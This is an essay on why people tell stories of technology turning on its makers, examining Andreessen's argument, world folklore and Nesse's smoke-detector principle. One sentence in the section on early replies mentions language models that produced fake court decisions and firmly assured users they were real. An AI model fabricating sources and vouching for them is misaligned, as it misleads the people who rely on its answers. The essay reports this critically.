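# Why people tell stories of technology turning on its makers, and what this says about real risks

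## What is claimed about stories of technology turning on its makers?

People have long told *rebellion stories*, in which a tool, a machine or an artificial being turns against the people who made or used it. In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), a student builds a living creature that kills people he loves. In James Cameron's *Terminator* films, a military computer system tries to exterminate humanity. Some writers explain these stories as warnings, others as a side effect of how human minds work. A few also draw practical lessons about present technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), but they disagree about whether people who understand where the fear comes from can put it aside or whether a fear with that sort of origin deserves consideration.

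Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, argued in two short paragraphs for putting such stories aside. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He published the essay in June 2023 and, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, wrote it because of the "hysterical freakout" about AI that he saw in Washington.

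He answers five worries about AI, and the passage on myth opens his answer to the first, that AI will kill everyone. That would be an *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone is an existential risk, but an epidemic that kills one person in ten is a catastrophe of a lesser kind, because the survivors can rebuild.

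Andreessen writes that the fear of technology turning on its makers is "deeply coded into our culture". He says the Greeks expressed it in the myth of Prometheus, whom the gods condemned to perpetual torture for bringing fire and technology to humans. Shelley retold it for modern readers in the novel she subtitled *The Modern Prometheus*, and newspapers now illustrate articles about AI with the red-eyed robot from *Terminator*. Andreessen writes that the "presumed evolutionary purpose" of this mythology is to make people seriously consider the risks of new technologies, and he accepts that such risks can be real, since fire can burn down whole cities. (The *warning account* is the claim that rebellion stories exist because they made people take the dangers of new technologies seriously.) But he objects that the mythology leaves out the benefits of fire, which also kept people warm and made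 civilisation possible, and that in practice it inflames emotion where people need analysis. He says premodern people "freaked out", and that their descendants can use reason instead.

### The argument in premises

Laid out in steps, with one step that Andreessen leaves unsaid, the argument runs as follows.

1. People today fear that AI will destroy humanity largely because their culture has handed down stories of that kind. (Unstated.)
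2. Those stories exist, presumably, because they moved people to take the dangers of new technologies seriously.
3. The stories leave out the benefits of new technologies, which far outweigh the harms in most cases and perhaps in all.
4. In practice the stories stir up destructive emotion at the expense of reasoned analysis.
5. People today can reason about the risks and need not react as premodern people did.
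6. *Conclusion:* people today should set aside the fear that the stories carry and judge AI by reason.

The argument needs premise 1, because someone whose worry about AI comes from an experiment she ran last month has no reason to change her mind when she hears about Prometheus. People who raise the alarm often give reasons like hers. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development of the most capable systems. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that he pointed to two warning signs, early indications of AI that improves itself and a recent incident involving the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face. Old stories may still affect how the public takes such news, but that is a weaker claim than premise 1 and needs its own evidence.

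Premise 2 depends on the word "presumed", and Andreessen cites no study for it. Premise 3 is also hedged, since he writes "most – all?". If only most new technologies bring more good than harm, a reader still has to find out whether AI is an exception.

The conclusion can be read as advice not to let an inherited fear replace one's own thinking, or as a claim that AI poses no danger of extinction. Almost everyone would accept the advice, including the people Andreessen is arguing with, but the claim is far more contentious. Andreessen does believe it, but he argues for it separately, in the paragraphs that follow, on the ground that AI is not alive and has no goals. He uses the passage on myth to explain why so many people believe something he thinks is false. People disagree about whether such an explanation can also count as a reason against the belief.

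### What Andreessen concedes

Just before he discusses myth, Andreessen calls the public mood about AI a *moral panic*, meaning public alarm out of proportion to its object, and says that every important new technology has set one off. He concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, so the existence of a panic doesn't mean there is nothing to be concerned about. But he argues that a panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern until people find serious problems harder to confront.

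Given this concession, Andreessen can't be read as arguing that people are safe because they are panicking. Of the five worries he discusses, he accepts the last, that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI to do harm, though he thinks existing laws and defensive uses of AI can deal with it. He then adds another danger, which he calls "probably the scariest" of all, that China will win global dominance in AI. His firm's announcement of a follow-up conversation, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), described the essay as an attempt to dispel fears "both real and imagined". So Andreessen does not object to fear in general, and he appeals to it himself when he thinks the danger is real.

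Andreessen attributes the fear of AI to more than inherited myth. He also draws an analogy with American alcohol prohibition, when sincere Baptist reformers campaigned for a ban and bootleggers got rich from it. He sorts people who warn about AI into true believers and those who would profit from regulation that keeps competitors out, and he compares the believers to an apocalypse cult. These explanations don't depend on one another. The warning account could be false even if some AI executives wanted rules that protect their market, or true even if none did.

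### Origin, effect and danger

The argument makes claims about where rebellion stories come from, how they affect people's judgement, and whether the danger is real. Each claim can be true without the others, as a simpler story shows. Suppose that parents who live beside a deep pond tell their small children that a creature under the water grabs anyone who comes too near. The parents tell the story to keep the children away from the edge. The children do keep away, and one or two of them grow up afraid to swim. There is no creature, but small children do drown in ponds. Proving that the parents made the creature up would not show whether the pond is dangerous.

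Each claim also calls for its own kind of evidence. Historians and anthropologists can study the stories' origins: how old they are, who told them and what the tellers thought they were for. Psychologists can test their effects by comparing people who have just read or watched such a story with people who have not. People who study the technology can assess the danger. Andreessen argues that the stories began as warnings, that they now cloud judgement, and that the danger they depict is not real. But a person could accept his account of the origin and reject the rest, or reject that account and still agree with him that AI is harmless.

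### What "evolutionary" might mean

The phrase "evolutionary purpose" could refer to more than one process, and Andreessen does not choose between them.

In biology, an *adaptation* is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors survive or reproduce. People blink when something flies at their face because ancestors who blinked kept their eyesight. A *by-product* is a side effect of other traits and was not itself selected for. Blood is red because the molecule that carries oxygen happens to be red, not because the colour helped anyone survive. If the fear of rebellious machines is a by-product, perhaps of an old wariness of strangers, then it has no evolutionary purpose, and premise 2 fails however common the stories are.

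*Cultural evolution* is change in what a population believes and tells, which happens because people remember some ideas and pass them on more than others. A weather proverb that rhymes will outlast one that doesn't, even if the unrhymed one gives the better forecast. Two centuries are too short for natural selection to have shaped anyone's response to *Frankenstein* in particular. Biology could at most have supplied an older readiness to find such plots gripping, and the rest of the response would have come from telling and retelling the stories. People may have kept rebellion stories because the stories helped them avoid harm, or simply because they were exciting. The warning account has to show that the first explanation is right, because otherwise it makes no sense to say that the stories are *for* warning.

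### The same explanation, turned around

If the warning account is true, a reader can draw the opposite lesson from Andreessen's. On that account, people kept these stories because listeners who heeded them escaped harm that careless people suffered. The stories are then inherited advice, and anyone who discards them should be able to say why the advice no longer applies. Saying that the stories were meant to frighten people isn't enough, because warnings about real dangers can be meant to frighten people too.

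Even if the stories made people take dangers seriously, as the warning account claims, it doesn't follow that people were right to do so, or that a story about fire or clay teaches anything about software. A warning that was accurate when a story was first told may also no longer apply.

The two lessons differ mainly in which mistake they aim to prevent. A warning system gives a *false alarm* when it sounds without danger, like a dog barking at the postman, and commits a *miss* when it stays silent in danger, like a dog sleeping through a burglary. Andreessen worries about false alarms, because frightened people may refuse a technology that would have done them good. Those who would heed the stories worry about misses. Knowing that the dog was bred to guard the house isn't enough to decide whether to get up when it barks at three in the morning. Its owner needs to know how often it barks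 at nothing, how often burglars come, and the consequences of getting up or staying in bed.

Andreessen thinks a false alarm about AI would do great harm. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published four months after the essay, Andreessen (2023) wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" if somebody prevented the AI. Near the start of the manifesto, under the heading "Lies", he lists the gloomy things people hear about technology, including the myth of Prometheus, which in updated forms such as *Frankenstein*, Oppenheimer and *Terminator* "haunts our nightmares". In the June essay he granted that the myth had a sensible function but criticised how it works in practice. In the October manifesto he does not discuss what it might be for, and presents it only as part of a campaign of discouragement. Oppenheimer is an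 odd inclusion on either reading, since J. Robert Oppenheimer was a real physicist who directed the building of a real bomb.

### The first replies

Several of the literary critic Alan Jacobs's marginal notes on Andreessen's essay concern its argument from myth. Jacobs guessed that Andreessen had never read *Frankenstein*. Beside the remark about burning cities, he noted that this was the essay's first example of a technology doing harm and wondered whether there would be another. Andreessen had cited an archive of past panics about technology, and Jacobs asked where in it he could find the people who had correctly predicted bad outcomes. He also complained that Andreessen had promised to consider the arguments for AI risk on their merits and had then called the people who make them a cult. In the same notes, Jacobs says he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. His objection to Andreessen's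 reasoning carries more weight because he shares that part of the conclusion.

Early critics also answered Andreessen's assurance that people build, own and control AI by arguing that ownership and good intentions do not guarantee control. The engineers who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant, for example, did not want a meltdown. Jacobs made a similar point with a smaller example, language models that produced fake court decisions and firm assurances that the decisions were real, although nobody had designed them to.

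Virginia Postrel, who writes about technology and commerce and broadly shares Andreessen's view of progress, disputed the leading example for premise 2. In PRINT's *The Myth of Prometheus is Not a Cautionary Tale*, she argued that he had misread the Greek myth. In her reading, Prometheus steals fire to save humanity from Zeus, who plans to destroy it, and his punishment shows Zeus's tyranny, not the dangers of fire. If she is right, the oldest story on Andreessen's list is about gratitude and can't be explained as a warning about technology. This does limited damage to his case, because he could drop Prometheus and still cite the robot stories. But it suggests that he had himself absorbed the reading of the myth that he wanted people to get over.

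### Andreessen's position since 2023

Andreessen does not appear to have withdrawn or developed the evolutionary explanation. As of October 2026, the latest entry in the archive of his Substack newsletter, where both 2023 texts appeared, was from July 2024. In May 2026 he discussed growing public fear of automation and surveillance with Rogan in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), and he still expected AI's long-term effect to be overwhelmingly positive.

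Andreessen now explains the fear more through economics than mythology. *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, June 2026) traces many common fears of technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity. He also argues, according to a summary in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), that both the utopians and the doomers expect change to come faster than it will in a messy world of eight billion people. That argument doesn't depend on any theory of Prometheus. He still uses old stories when they suit him. A Polish profile, Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), recounts how Rogan challenged him to sell AI to the public. After some stammering, Andreessen brought up Isaac Newton's search for the secret of alchemy and called AI a kind of alchemy that turns sand into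 thought. The manifesto contains nearly the same image.

The few sentences Andreessen wrote about myth in 2023 still matter because, according to the profile, he now sits on the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, and by a *New York Times* count his firm and its two founders are together the largest disclosed donor of the current election cycle.

Other sceptics think the stories benefit AI companies. After an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, *Prospect*'s *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argued that the AI industry has capitalised on a long cultural history of tales about intelligent machines, which help companies present their products as awesomely powerful. On this view, the stories make the public too ready to believe the people who build AI, whereas Andreessen thinks they make the public too hostile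 to those people.

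## How old and how widespread are these stories, and what do they warn against?

The things that rebel in the older stories are usually familiar objects, whereas the warning account implies they should be new technologies. In Maya and Andean stories, the rebels are grinding stones, which people in the Americas had used for thousands of years. In a Japanese story, they are household goods almost a century old. Among the best-known cases, an invention that nobody has tried before first appears in the nineteenth century.

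### Tools with a grievance

Anonymous K'iche' Maya writers in the highlands of Guatemala wrote down the *Popol Vuh*, their people's account of creation, in the 1550s. It survives because a Dominican friar, Francisco Ximénez, copied it around 1700. In the story, the gods want creatures who will speak to them and remember them. The animals can only squawk and roar, and a person made of mud falls apart in water. The gods then carve people out of wood, who talk, build houses and have children but never think of their makers. So the gods send a flood, and the wooden people's own animals and kitchen tools attack them too. The dogs complain that their owners beat them and gave them nothing to eat. The grinding stones say they were used from dawn to dusk and will now grind the people. The pots and griddles, sooty from years on the fire, say they will burn their owners in return. A few of the wooden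 people escape, and their descendants are the monkeys.

The wooden people are at fault for forgetting the gods and for treating their animals and tools badly. They could have saved themselves by praying and perhaps by feeding their dogs. No one in the story blames them for inventing tools such as the griddle. The gods made the wooden people, so from the gods' side this is a story about makers who destroy a failed product.

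The tools in the Japanese *Tsukumogami ki*, or "record of tool specters", have a similar complaint. Reider (2009), in *Animating Objects*, dates the tale to the Muromachi period (1336–1573). A courtier noted in his diary in 1485 that he had seen a set of scrolls about tool specters at the Imperial Palace, so the story is at least that old. It is set some five centuries earlier, in the 960s.

In Reider's (2009) translation of *Tsukumogami ki 付喪神記 (The Record of Tool Specters)*, tools receive souls after a hundred years and begin to trick people. To prevent this, every household throws its old tools into the alley before New Year, while they are still a year short. The tools are furious, because they have served faithfully for decades and now lie in the street where oxen and horses kick them. A Buddhist rosary called Ichiren advises the others to repay hostility with kindness, and a club beats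 him nearly to death for it. The rest turn into specters on the lunar New Year's Eve, with help from a creation god, and move to the hills behind the capital. There they eat people and cattle, build a castle out of flesh, drink, and write poetry about cherry blossom.

Armed divine boys eventually defeat the specters with flaming wheels but offer to spare them if they give up revenge. The specters agree, find Ichiren, apologise, study under him and become Buddhas. The precaution meant to keep people safe from old tools provokes the massacre, which a little gratitude from the owners would have prevented.

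This tale's purpose is clear from its last lines, which urge the audience to leave other forms of Buddhism for the esoteric Shingon school. Reider argues that the author mainly wanted to spread Shingon doctrine, especially the teaching that even things without minds can reach enlightenment, and that he used an existing belief in tool specters to do it. The puns and parodies suggest he also enjoyed himself. Reider's reading fits the plot better than a warning about technology does, because half the story is about what happens to the tools after they repent. Living tools also became less frightening over time, and Reider notes that in eighteenth-century Japanese comic books they are often small helpers with no grudge against anyone.

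### The death of the sun

Around 1600, somebody in the Peruvian highlands east of Lima wrote down local traditions in Quechua, probably for Francisco de Ávila, a priest who was campaigning against the native religion. In one short chapter of this Huarochirí manuscript, the sun dies and darkness lasts five days. Rocks bang against each other, mortars and grinding stones begin to eat people, and llamas start to herd men. The narrator adds that Christians think this was the darkness that followed the death of Jesus.

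The people in the chapter have not mistreated their llamas or neglected a god, so there is nothing they should have done differently. The tools stop behaving like tools because the whole order of the world has broken down, and the stones and llamas stop behaving normally for the same reason. The story would be useless as a warning, since listeners can't prevent the sun's death by taking care with their mortars.

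A much older version may survive in pictures. The Moche of Peru's north coast left no writing, but they painted scenes in which objects have arms and legs. Museo Larco's *Ceramic ceremonial vessel that represents a mythological scene of rebellion* describes a bottle with one such scene, made between AD 1 and 800. An Owl God and a Moon Goddess stand in the centre. Below them, eleven warriors walk along threads that unwind from skeins with snakes' heads, while a priestess handles the skeins among weaving tools in human form. Fine clothes and ornaments, also in human form, fill the top.

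The museum's label presents this as the myth of the revolt of the objects, but archaeologists have disagreed about that reading. Walter Krickeberg proposed in 1928 that the pictures and the myths were connected. Patricia Lyon objected in the 1980s that their details don't match. Quilter replied in *The Moche Revolt of the Objects* (2017, first printed in 1990) that the basic ideas do. He reads the Owl and the Woman as the forces of night, which rise against the sun. The sun, shown as a god with rays, puts down the revolt and restores order. He finds the theme in a mural at the Huaca de la Luna temple, on two bottles and in several abbreviated scenes. He also suggests that late Moche artists stressed the military side of the story because their own society was in crisis.

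Quilter has to interpret the pictures using texts written down some eight centuries or more after the Moche painted them, and one of those texts comes from Guatemala. If Lyon is right, the bottles show living objects but not necessarily the revolt in later Andean stories. Even if Quilter is right, the objects are taking part in a war between night and day. The Moche had always been weavers, and nothing in his account suggests that the loom was a risky innovation.

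### Forgetting how to stop it

Engineers will find the sorcerer's apprentice more familiar. The Greek satirist Lucian told the story in the second century AD, in a dialogue called *The Lover of Lies*. A character named Eucrates claims he once travelled with an Egyptian magician who could dress up a broom or a pestle and use a spell to make it do housework. Eucrates overheard the spell, and the next day, while the magician was out, he ordered a pestle to fetch water. It obeyed, but he didn't know the words to make it stop. When the house began to flood, he split the pestle with an axe, and both halves carried water until the magician came home and turned them back into wood.

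Goethe, who probably knew Lucian's dialogue through a German translation, turned the story into a ballad in 1797, with a broom and a frantic apprentice. The pestle and the broom both keep doing what they were told to do, and neither has a grievance. The master has used the magic for years without an accident. The apprentice needed another lesson, or the patience to wait for one. Lucian was making fun of educated people who believe such stories, including Eucrates, and had little interest in warning anyone about magic.

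Other folktales describe the same fault. In one widespread story about why the sea is salty, a man orders a magic mill to grind salt and never orders it to stop, so it keeps grinding at the bottom of the ocean.

Early stories of the golem, a man of clay whom a learned Jew brings to life, contain no rebellion. The Babylonian Talmud, from around AD 500, mentions a rabbi who created a man and sent him to a colleague. The colleague spoke to the man, got no answer, and told him to return to dust. The danger appears in later versions, such as a tale the German scholar Christoph Arnold reported in 1674 about Rabbi Elijah of Chełm in Poland, whose golem did the housework and grew a little taller every day. It had the Hebrew word for truth on its forehead, and erasing the first letter left the word for dead. The rabbi waited until he could no longer reach its forehead. He told the golem to take off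 his boots, rubbed out the letter when it bent down, and died under the falling clay.

The more famous golem of Prague belongs to Rabbi Judah Loew, who died in 1609, though writers first linked him to the legend in print in the nineteenth century. In one version, he takes the life-giving name out of the golem's mouth every Friday before the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets, and the golem rampages until he removes the name. Both rabbis know how to stop their golem, but Elijah of Chełm waits too long and Loew misses a routine he has carried out many times. These stories come closer to a useful warning about machines than anything in the *Popol Vuh*, but their lesson is about upkeep, and it applies equally well to ordinary machines such as boilers.

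### New kinds of being

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein makes his creature by a method nobody has used before. He later tells the explorer who rescues him to learn from his example "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge", a line that supports reading the book as a warning against reckless science.

The creature gives a different explanation, saying that he was good and that misery made him a fiend. Victor ran from him in disgust on the night he woke, and nearly everyone who saw him afterwards fled or attacked him. Only a blind old man received him kindly. Postrel sides with the creature in a footnote to her essay in PRINT. She describes Victor as a father who abandons his child, and points out that the creature becomes deadly only after people have rejected him for his looks. She thinks the most reasonable political reading of the novel is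 as a parable of slavery and rebellion. If she is right, Victor could have prevented the murders by not abandoning the creature.

In the novel, Victor also weighs the risk of human extinction. The creature asks for a companion and promises to leave for South America with her. Victor agrees and nearly finishes making her, but then he imagines the pair having children and starting a "race of devils" that might threaten the human species. He tears the second creature apart. The first, who has been watching through the window, kills Victor's best friend and later Victor's bride. Shelley never reveals whether the extinction would have happened, so readers can't know whether Victor's precaution saved humanity or only led to the two deaths.

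Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) best fits the account of these stories as warnings, and its machines never rebel. A traveller reaches a country that imprisons him for carrying a watch. He learns that, centuries earlier, a professor had argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and would end up ruling the people who tended them. The Erewhonians believed him and destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The civil war over the question is said to have halved the population.

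Butler had tried out the idea in 1863 in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, which applied Darwin's theory to machines and called for war to the death against them. In both texts, the problem is new technology and how fast it changes, and the remedy is to get rid of it early. But *Erewhon* is a satire, and it is hard to say which side Butler is mocking. He includes another Erewhonian author, who says that machines are only extra limbs, and his traveller finds the whole business absurd. A reader could take the book as a warning about professors more than about machines.

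Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. The robots are artificial workers of flesh and blood. A factory sells them by the million, governments arm them, and they kill every human being except one builder who still works with his hands. Critics often read the play as a story of slave revolt. As the robots surround the factory, the people inside argue about who is to blame. One scientist confesses that he made some of the robots more human because the director's wife asked him to. The business manager replies that a few hundred altered robots can't have mattered and blames the sheer number that customers ordered. The builder blames science, technology and everyone present. Čapek doesn't settle the argument, so the new design is only one of several possible causes of the revolt.

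### What Prometheus gave away

Andreessen's first example was Prometheus. Postrel replied that the myth is about a benefactor, which is largely right for the play she quotes, *Prometheus Bound*. The play dates from the fifth century BC and is traditionally attributed to Aeschylus, though many scholars doubt he wrote it. In the passage quoted in PRINT, Prometheus lists his gifts. People had been living in sunless caves like ants, and he taught them to build houses, to read the stars for the seasons, to count and write, to harness animals and to sail. None of these gifts harms anyone in the passage. Zeus punishes Prometheus for his giving, and the play portrays him sympathetically.

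Postrel's account fits the older poet Hesiod less well. In his poems, from around 700 BC, Prometheus cheats Zeus over a sacrifice, Zeus takes fire away from humans, and Prometheus steals it back in a fennel stalk. Zeus then punishes humans as well, by having the smith god Hephaestus make a woman, Pandora, out of earth. She opens a jar that lets disease and hard work into the world. So in this Greek version, people end up worse off after the theft of fire. Hesiod's moral is that nobody can outwit Zeus. Pandora is an artificial being who brings disaster, but she does exactly what her makers want, and the disaster falls on other people.

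Plato's dialogue *Protagoras* comes nearer to a worry about technology. In it, Prometheus gives humans fire and technical skill, but they don't know how to live together, and they wrong one another so badly that they risk dying out. To save them, Zeus sends them justice and a sense of shame. In Plato's version, people are in danger from one another, and better tools don't remove that danger.

The subtitle of Shelley's *Frankenstein*, *The Modern Prometheus*, probably helped readers confuse the two stories. Roman writers also described Prometheus as the craftsman who shaped the first humans from clay, and in that role he resembles Victor Frankenstein. Readers who compared the two could easily come to think that in the Greek story, too, the creation turns on its maker.

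### Shared descent or separate invention?

Maya authors and Andean villagers both described grinding stones that attack people during a cosmic disaster. They may have inherited the idea from common ancestors, one people may have borrowed it from another, or each may have invented it. The answer matters for the warning account because many separate inventions would suggest that something in human life keeps producing the story, whereas a single invention that spread would show only that people liked it enough to repeat it.

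Folklorists break stories into motifs. Berezkin (2019), in *A motif's age and ways to determine it*, defines a motif as any element of a text that people replicate, whether an episode, an image or a personal name. Berezkin and Duvakin, in *World mythology and folklore*, sort the oral traditions of roughly a thousand peoples by motif. One entry is "The objects' revolt", in which household objects, stones, trees or domestic animals turn into wild beasts and monsters during or before a world cataclysm such as a flood or a great darkness. In a variant told by the Surui of the Brazilian Amazon, the revolt happens in a particular place at night, without a cataclysm.

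This definition covers the *Popol Vuh* and the Huarochirí manuscript. It would exclude the stories of the golem, the water-carrying pestle and the Japanese tools, since none of them requires the world to end. It also groups trees and domestic animals with tools, which makes sense if the theme is a world turned upside down but would be strange if the theme were technology.

Berezkin and Duvakin list the salt-grinding mill separately. They divide the Prometheus story among several entries, including the theft of fire, God's punishment of those who stole it, and the strong man in chains who dared to confront God, and the fire doesn't attack anyone in any of them. They also record the reverse of the revolt, in which a hero arrives in a country where people fear objects or plants that attack them, easily overcomes these things and turns them into what they are now. These stories place the danger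 in the past, before the safe world the listener lives in.

A motif's distribution can give clues to its age, but only when combined with outside evidence. Berezkin (2026), in *Распространение мотивов, характерных для устных повествований с зооморфными участниками*, a study of stories about animals, explains that folklore has no internal chronology, so the date when someone recorded a tale doesn't show how old it is. Berezkin therefore estimates the age of motifs from the great migrations. People reached the Americas about 15,000 years ago, so a motif that is common both there and on the Pacific side of Asia, far from the Bering Strait, was probably already in Asia before they left. A motif shared with Africa south of the Sahara should be older still, from before modern humans spread out of Africa 45,000 to 50,000 years ago.

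The reasoning is stronger when the stories share an odd detail that nobody would need to invent. In one of Berezkin's examples, a character hides her children, claims to have killed them, and so tricks another into killing her own. In both southern Africa and Australia, the characters are two similar-looking kinds of large ground bird, such as an ostrich and a bustard. Berezkin still calls an African origin for such animal tales less certain, because it rests on very few parallels. Elsewhere he finds a motif in Morocco and Cameroon but draws no conclusion from it, since isolated coincidences can occur with any motif.

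His caution applies to the revolt of the objects too. The Japanese and Andean versions have little in common beyond angry household goods, and people readily imagine objects as agents for psychological reasons, so the two could easily have arisen separately rather than from a single story 15,000 years old. The American cases resemble each other more closely. Quilter takes them for variants of one ancient Native American myth and thinks simple borrowing can no longer explain the likeness. *Genes and Myths*, by Korotayev, Berezkin and colleagues, gives such a view some general support. It found that the distribution of motifs correlates rather tightly with genetic lineages, as it would if migrants had carried their stories with them, though a general correlation can't show that this particular story travelled that way.

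Another method is adapted from biology. In *Comparative phylogenetic analyses uncover the ancient roots of Indo-European folktales* (2016), Sara Graça da Silva and Jamshid Tehrani recorded which of 275 tales of magic each of 50 Indo-European-speaking peoples told. They tested whether peoples with closely related languages shared a tale more often than chance would predict, even after allowing for neighbours copying each other. For the tales that passed, they used the language family tree to estimate how likely it was that the common ancestors at each fork had already told them. If Norwegians, Indians and most of the peoples between them on the tree tell a story, the simplest explanation is that it goes back to the ancestor of them all.

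The tale they traced furthest back was "The Smith and the Devil", which they placed in the Bronze Age, perhaps five or six thousand years ago. A blacksmith sells his soul to an evil being in return for the power to weld anything to anything. He then uses that power to stick the being to an immovable object and escapes the bargain. The folklorist John Lindow doubted so early a date because the reconstructed vocabulary of the first Indo-European speakers contains little about metalworking and perhaps no word for a smith.

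One of the oldest stories about technology that anyone has tried to date is about a craftsman whose skill saves him, and it has no rebelling tools. The method used to date it would not settle the age of the American story of tools revolting, because K'iche' and Quechua belong to different language families and there is no agreed family tree joining them.

### What a fair sample would need

A list like the one above can't show that the fear of rebellious technology is universal, though writers who make that claim usually rely on one. Whoever compiles such a list looks for stories of rebellion and leaves out every people that has none. With about a thousand traditions to search, even a rare plot will turn up often enough to make a page-long list.

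Some of the stories on the list also share an origin. Goethe's broom descends from Lucian's pestle, so the two count as one invention. The *Popol Vuh*, the Huarochirí chapter and the Moche bottles may go back to a single myth, as Quilter thinks. Čapek worked in Prague and later compared his robots to the golem, so that legend may have influenced him. The nine titles may therefore have only five or six separate origins, or fewer if some of the other authors had heard of one another's sources.

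Berezkin mapped where the trickster appears in folklore and found strong anomalies in the distribution. Scholars usually treat this cunning figure, who lives by deceiving others, as a character that human nature produces everywhere. Nobody has shown that stories of rebellious tools are spread more evenly than trickster stories.

A fair test would fix the definition before anyone looked at the stories, including whether stories about angry dogs count. This is hard because a motif, as Berezkin (2022) describes it in *The motif as an ideal type, or Trickster episodes in Eurasian folklore*, is an analytical tool that scholars make for a particular kind of research. His own purpose is to follow the exchange of ideas between regions, and his entry for the revolt of the objects suits it. A study of fear of technology would need a different entry that separates tools from trees and records whether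 the tool was new.

The researchers would then have to choose peoples from different regions and language families, so that they didn't count a story repeatedly just because it had spread. They would also have to allow for how thoroughly collectors have worked in each place. Berezkin (2026) reports in *On the question of the genesis of regional clusters* that the traditions between the Aegean and the eastern Baltic have the largest number of registered motifs in the world. He has no data on indigenous folklore for Uruguay and most of Argentina, so a rebellion story may be missing there because nobody wrote one down.

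Above all, the count would have to include stories in which tools help their owners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 peoples in a sample of 200 tell of tools that attack their owners, while 120 tell of tables that lay themselves, boots that cover seven leagues at a step, or mills that grind out gold. It would be odd to conclude from the 20 that humanity deeply fears its tools. The researchers would also have to record who or what is to blame in each of the 20. The warning account is supported only if new technology is at fault more often than a starved dog, a forgotten god or a half-trained apprentice.

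## Could evolution have built the fear behind these stories?

Andreessen implied, when he wrote of an "evolutionary purpose", that natural selection may be part of the reason people find rebellion stories frightening, which even a complete count of the stories would not explain. Researchers have proposed several ways this could have happened. The most developed proposal is a general theory of alarms, which began as an attempt to understand things like coughing and fever.

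### The price of running away

Randolph Nesse, an American psychiatrist and a founder of evolutionary medicine, wondered why people ache, cough and worry so much more than they seem to need to. Doctors suppress these reactions with drugs every day, and most patients come to no harm. Nesse calculated that when a false alarm does little harm and a missed danger does great harm, natural selection should produce alarms that are mostly false. He recalls that he could not believe the result at first. He called it the *smoke-detector principle*, because people put up with a detector that goes off over burnt toast when a less sensitive one might stay silent in a real fire.

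The reasoning takes only a little arithmetic. An antelope hears a noise behind a bush and can run or stay. Running costs it some energy, *C*, whether or not a lion made the noise. Staying costs nothing if there is no lion, and a large loss, *L*, if there is. If the probability of a lion is *p*, staying costs *p* × *L* on average. The antelope does better to run whenever *C* is less than *p* × *L*, or in other words whenever

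*p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose that fleeing does the antelope 1 unit of harm and being caught does 1,000. Fleeing is then the better choice whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percent. At a chance of 0.5 percent, staying does 5 units of harm on average, so the antelope should run. At 0.05 percent, staying does half a unit, so it should go on eating. Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005) reaches the same threshold with a panicked flight that burns 300 kilocalories and an attack that does 300,000 kilocalories' worth of damage.

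This version assumes that running always saves the antelope. *What's Your Law?* (Nesse, 2004) gives a more general rule, in which *L* is only the loss that the response prevents. If running saves the antelope half the time, *L* falls to 500 and the threshold doubles to 0.2 percent. The paper adds a second rule for responses that vary in degree, such as fever or pain, which the body should increase until any further increase would do more harm than it prevents. Antelopes don't calculate any of this. Lions ate the ones that ran too rarely, hunger weakened the ones that ran too often, and the survivors passed on a tendency to run that fell between the two.

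The share of alarms that are false depends on both the threshold and how often the antelope hears noises of each loudness. Nesse wrote in 2005 that out of 1,000 flights at his threshold, 999 would be false alarms. In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), he concluded from a similar example with a threshold of 1 percent that 99 percent of responses would be false alarms. Those figures are right only for noises exactly at the threshold. The antelope also runs from louder noises, which are more likely to come from a lion, so a smaller share of those alarms are false.

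Suppose the antelope runs whenever the chance of a lion is above 0.1 percent. In a year it hears 9,000 faint rustles, with a lion behind 1 in 10,000 of them. It also hears 900 loud rustles, with a lion behind 1 in 100, and 100 growls, with a lion behind half. It ignores the faint rustles and runs from the other 1,000 sounds. Lions made 9 of the loud rustles and 50 of the growls, so 941 of its flights, or about 94 percent, are false alarms. If it heard 900 growls and 100 loud rustles instead, only about 55 percent would be false alarms, even though the threshold is the same.

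Nesse's own worked cases from 2005 vary just as widely. He assumes throughout that failing to respond to a real danger does 1,000 times as much harm as responding, and he varies the other assumptions. When half of all cues signal real danger, about 50 percent of responses are false alarms. When only a tenth do, the share rises to 89 percent, but it falls to 65 percent if the dangerous cues are also much easier to tell from harmless ones. He found no measurements of these frequencies for any biological alarm. So someone who calls worry about AI an oversensitive smoke detector can't conclude from the smoke detector principle that the worry is almost certainly baseless.

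The principle doesn't always favour caution either. Nesse points out that many towns forbid parking beside fire hydrants, although the chance that a fire engine will use a particular hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. He suspects towns would be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department.

### Snakes, sticks and missed chances

In 2000, the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss applied the same reasoning to beliefs and called it error management theory. In *Biases in Social Judgment* (2003), they argued that some biases are not flaws, because a mind that makes more errors may still avoid the more harmful ones. Many of their colleagues, by contrast, saw each newly discovered bias as further proof that human thinking is badly made.

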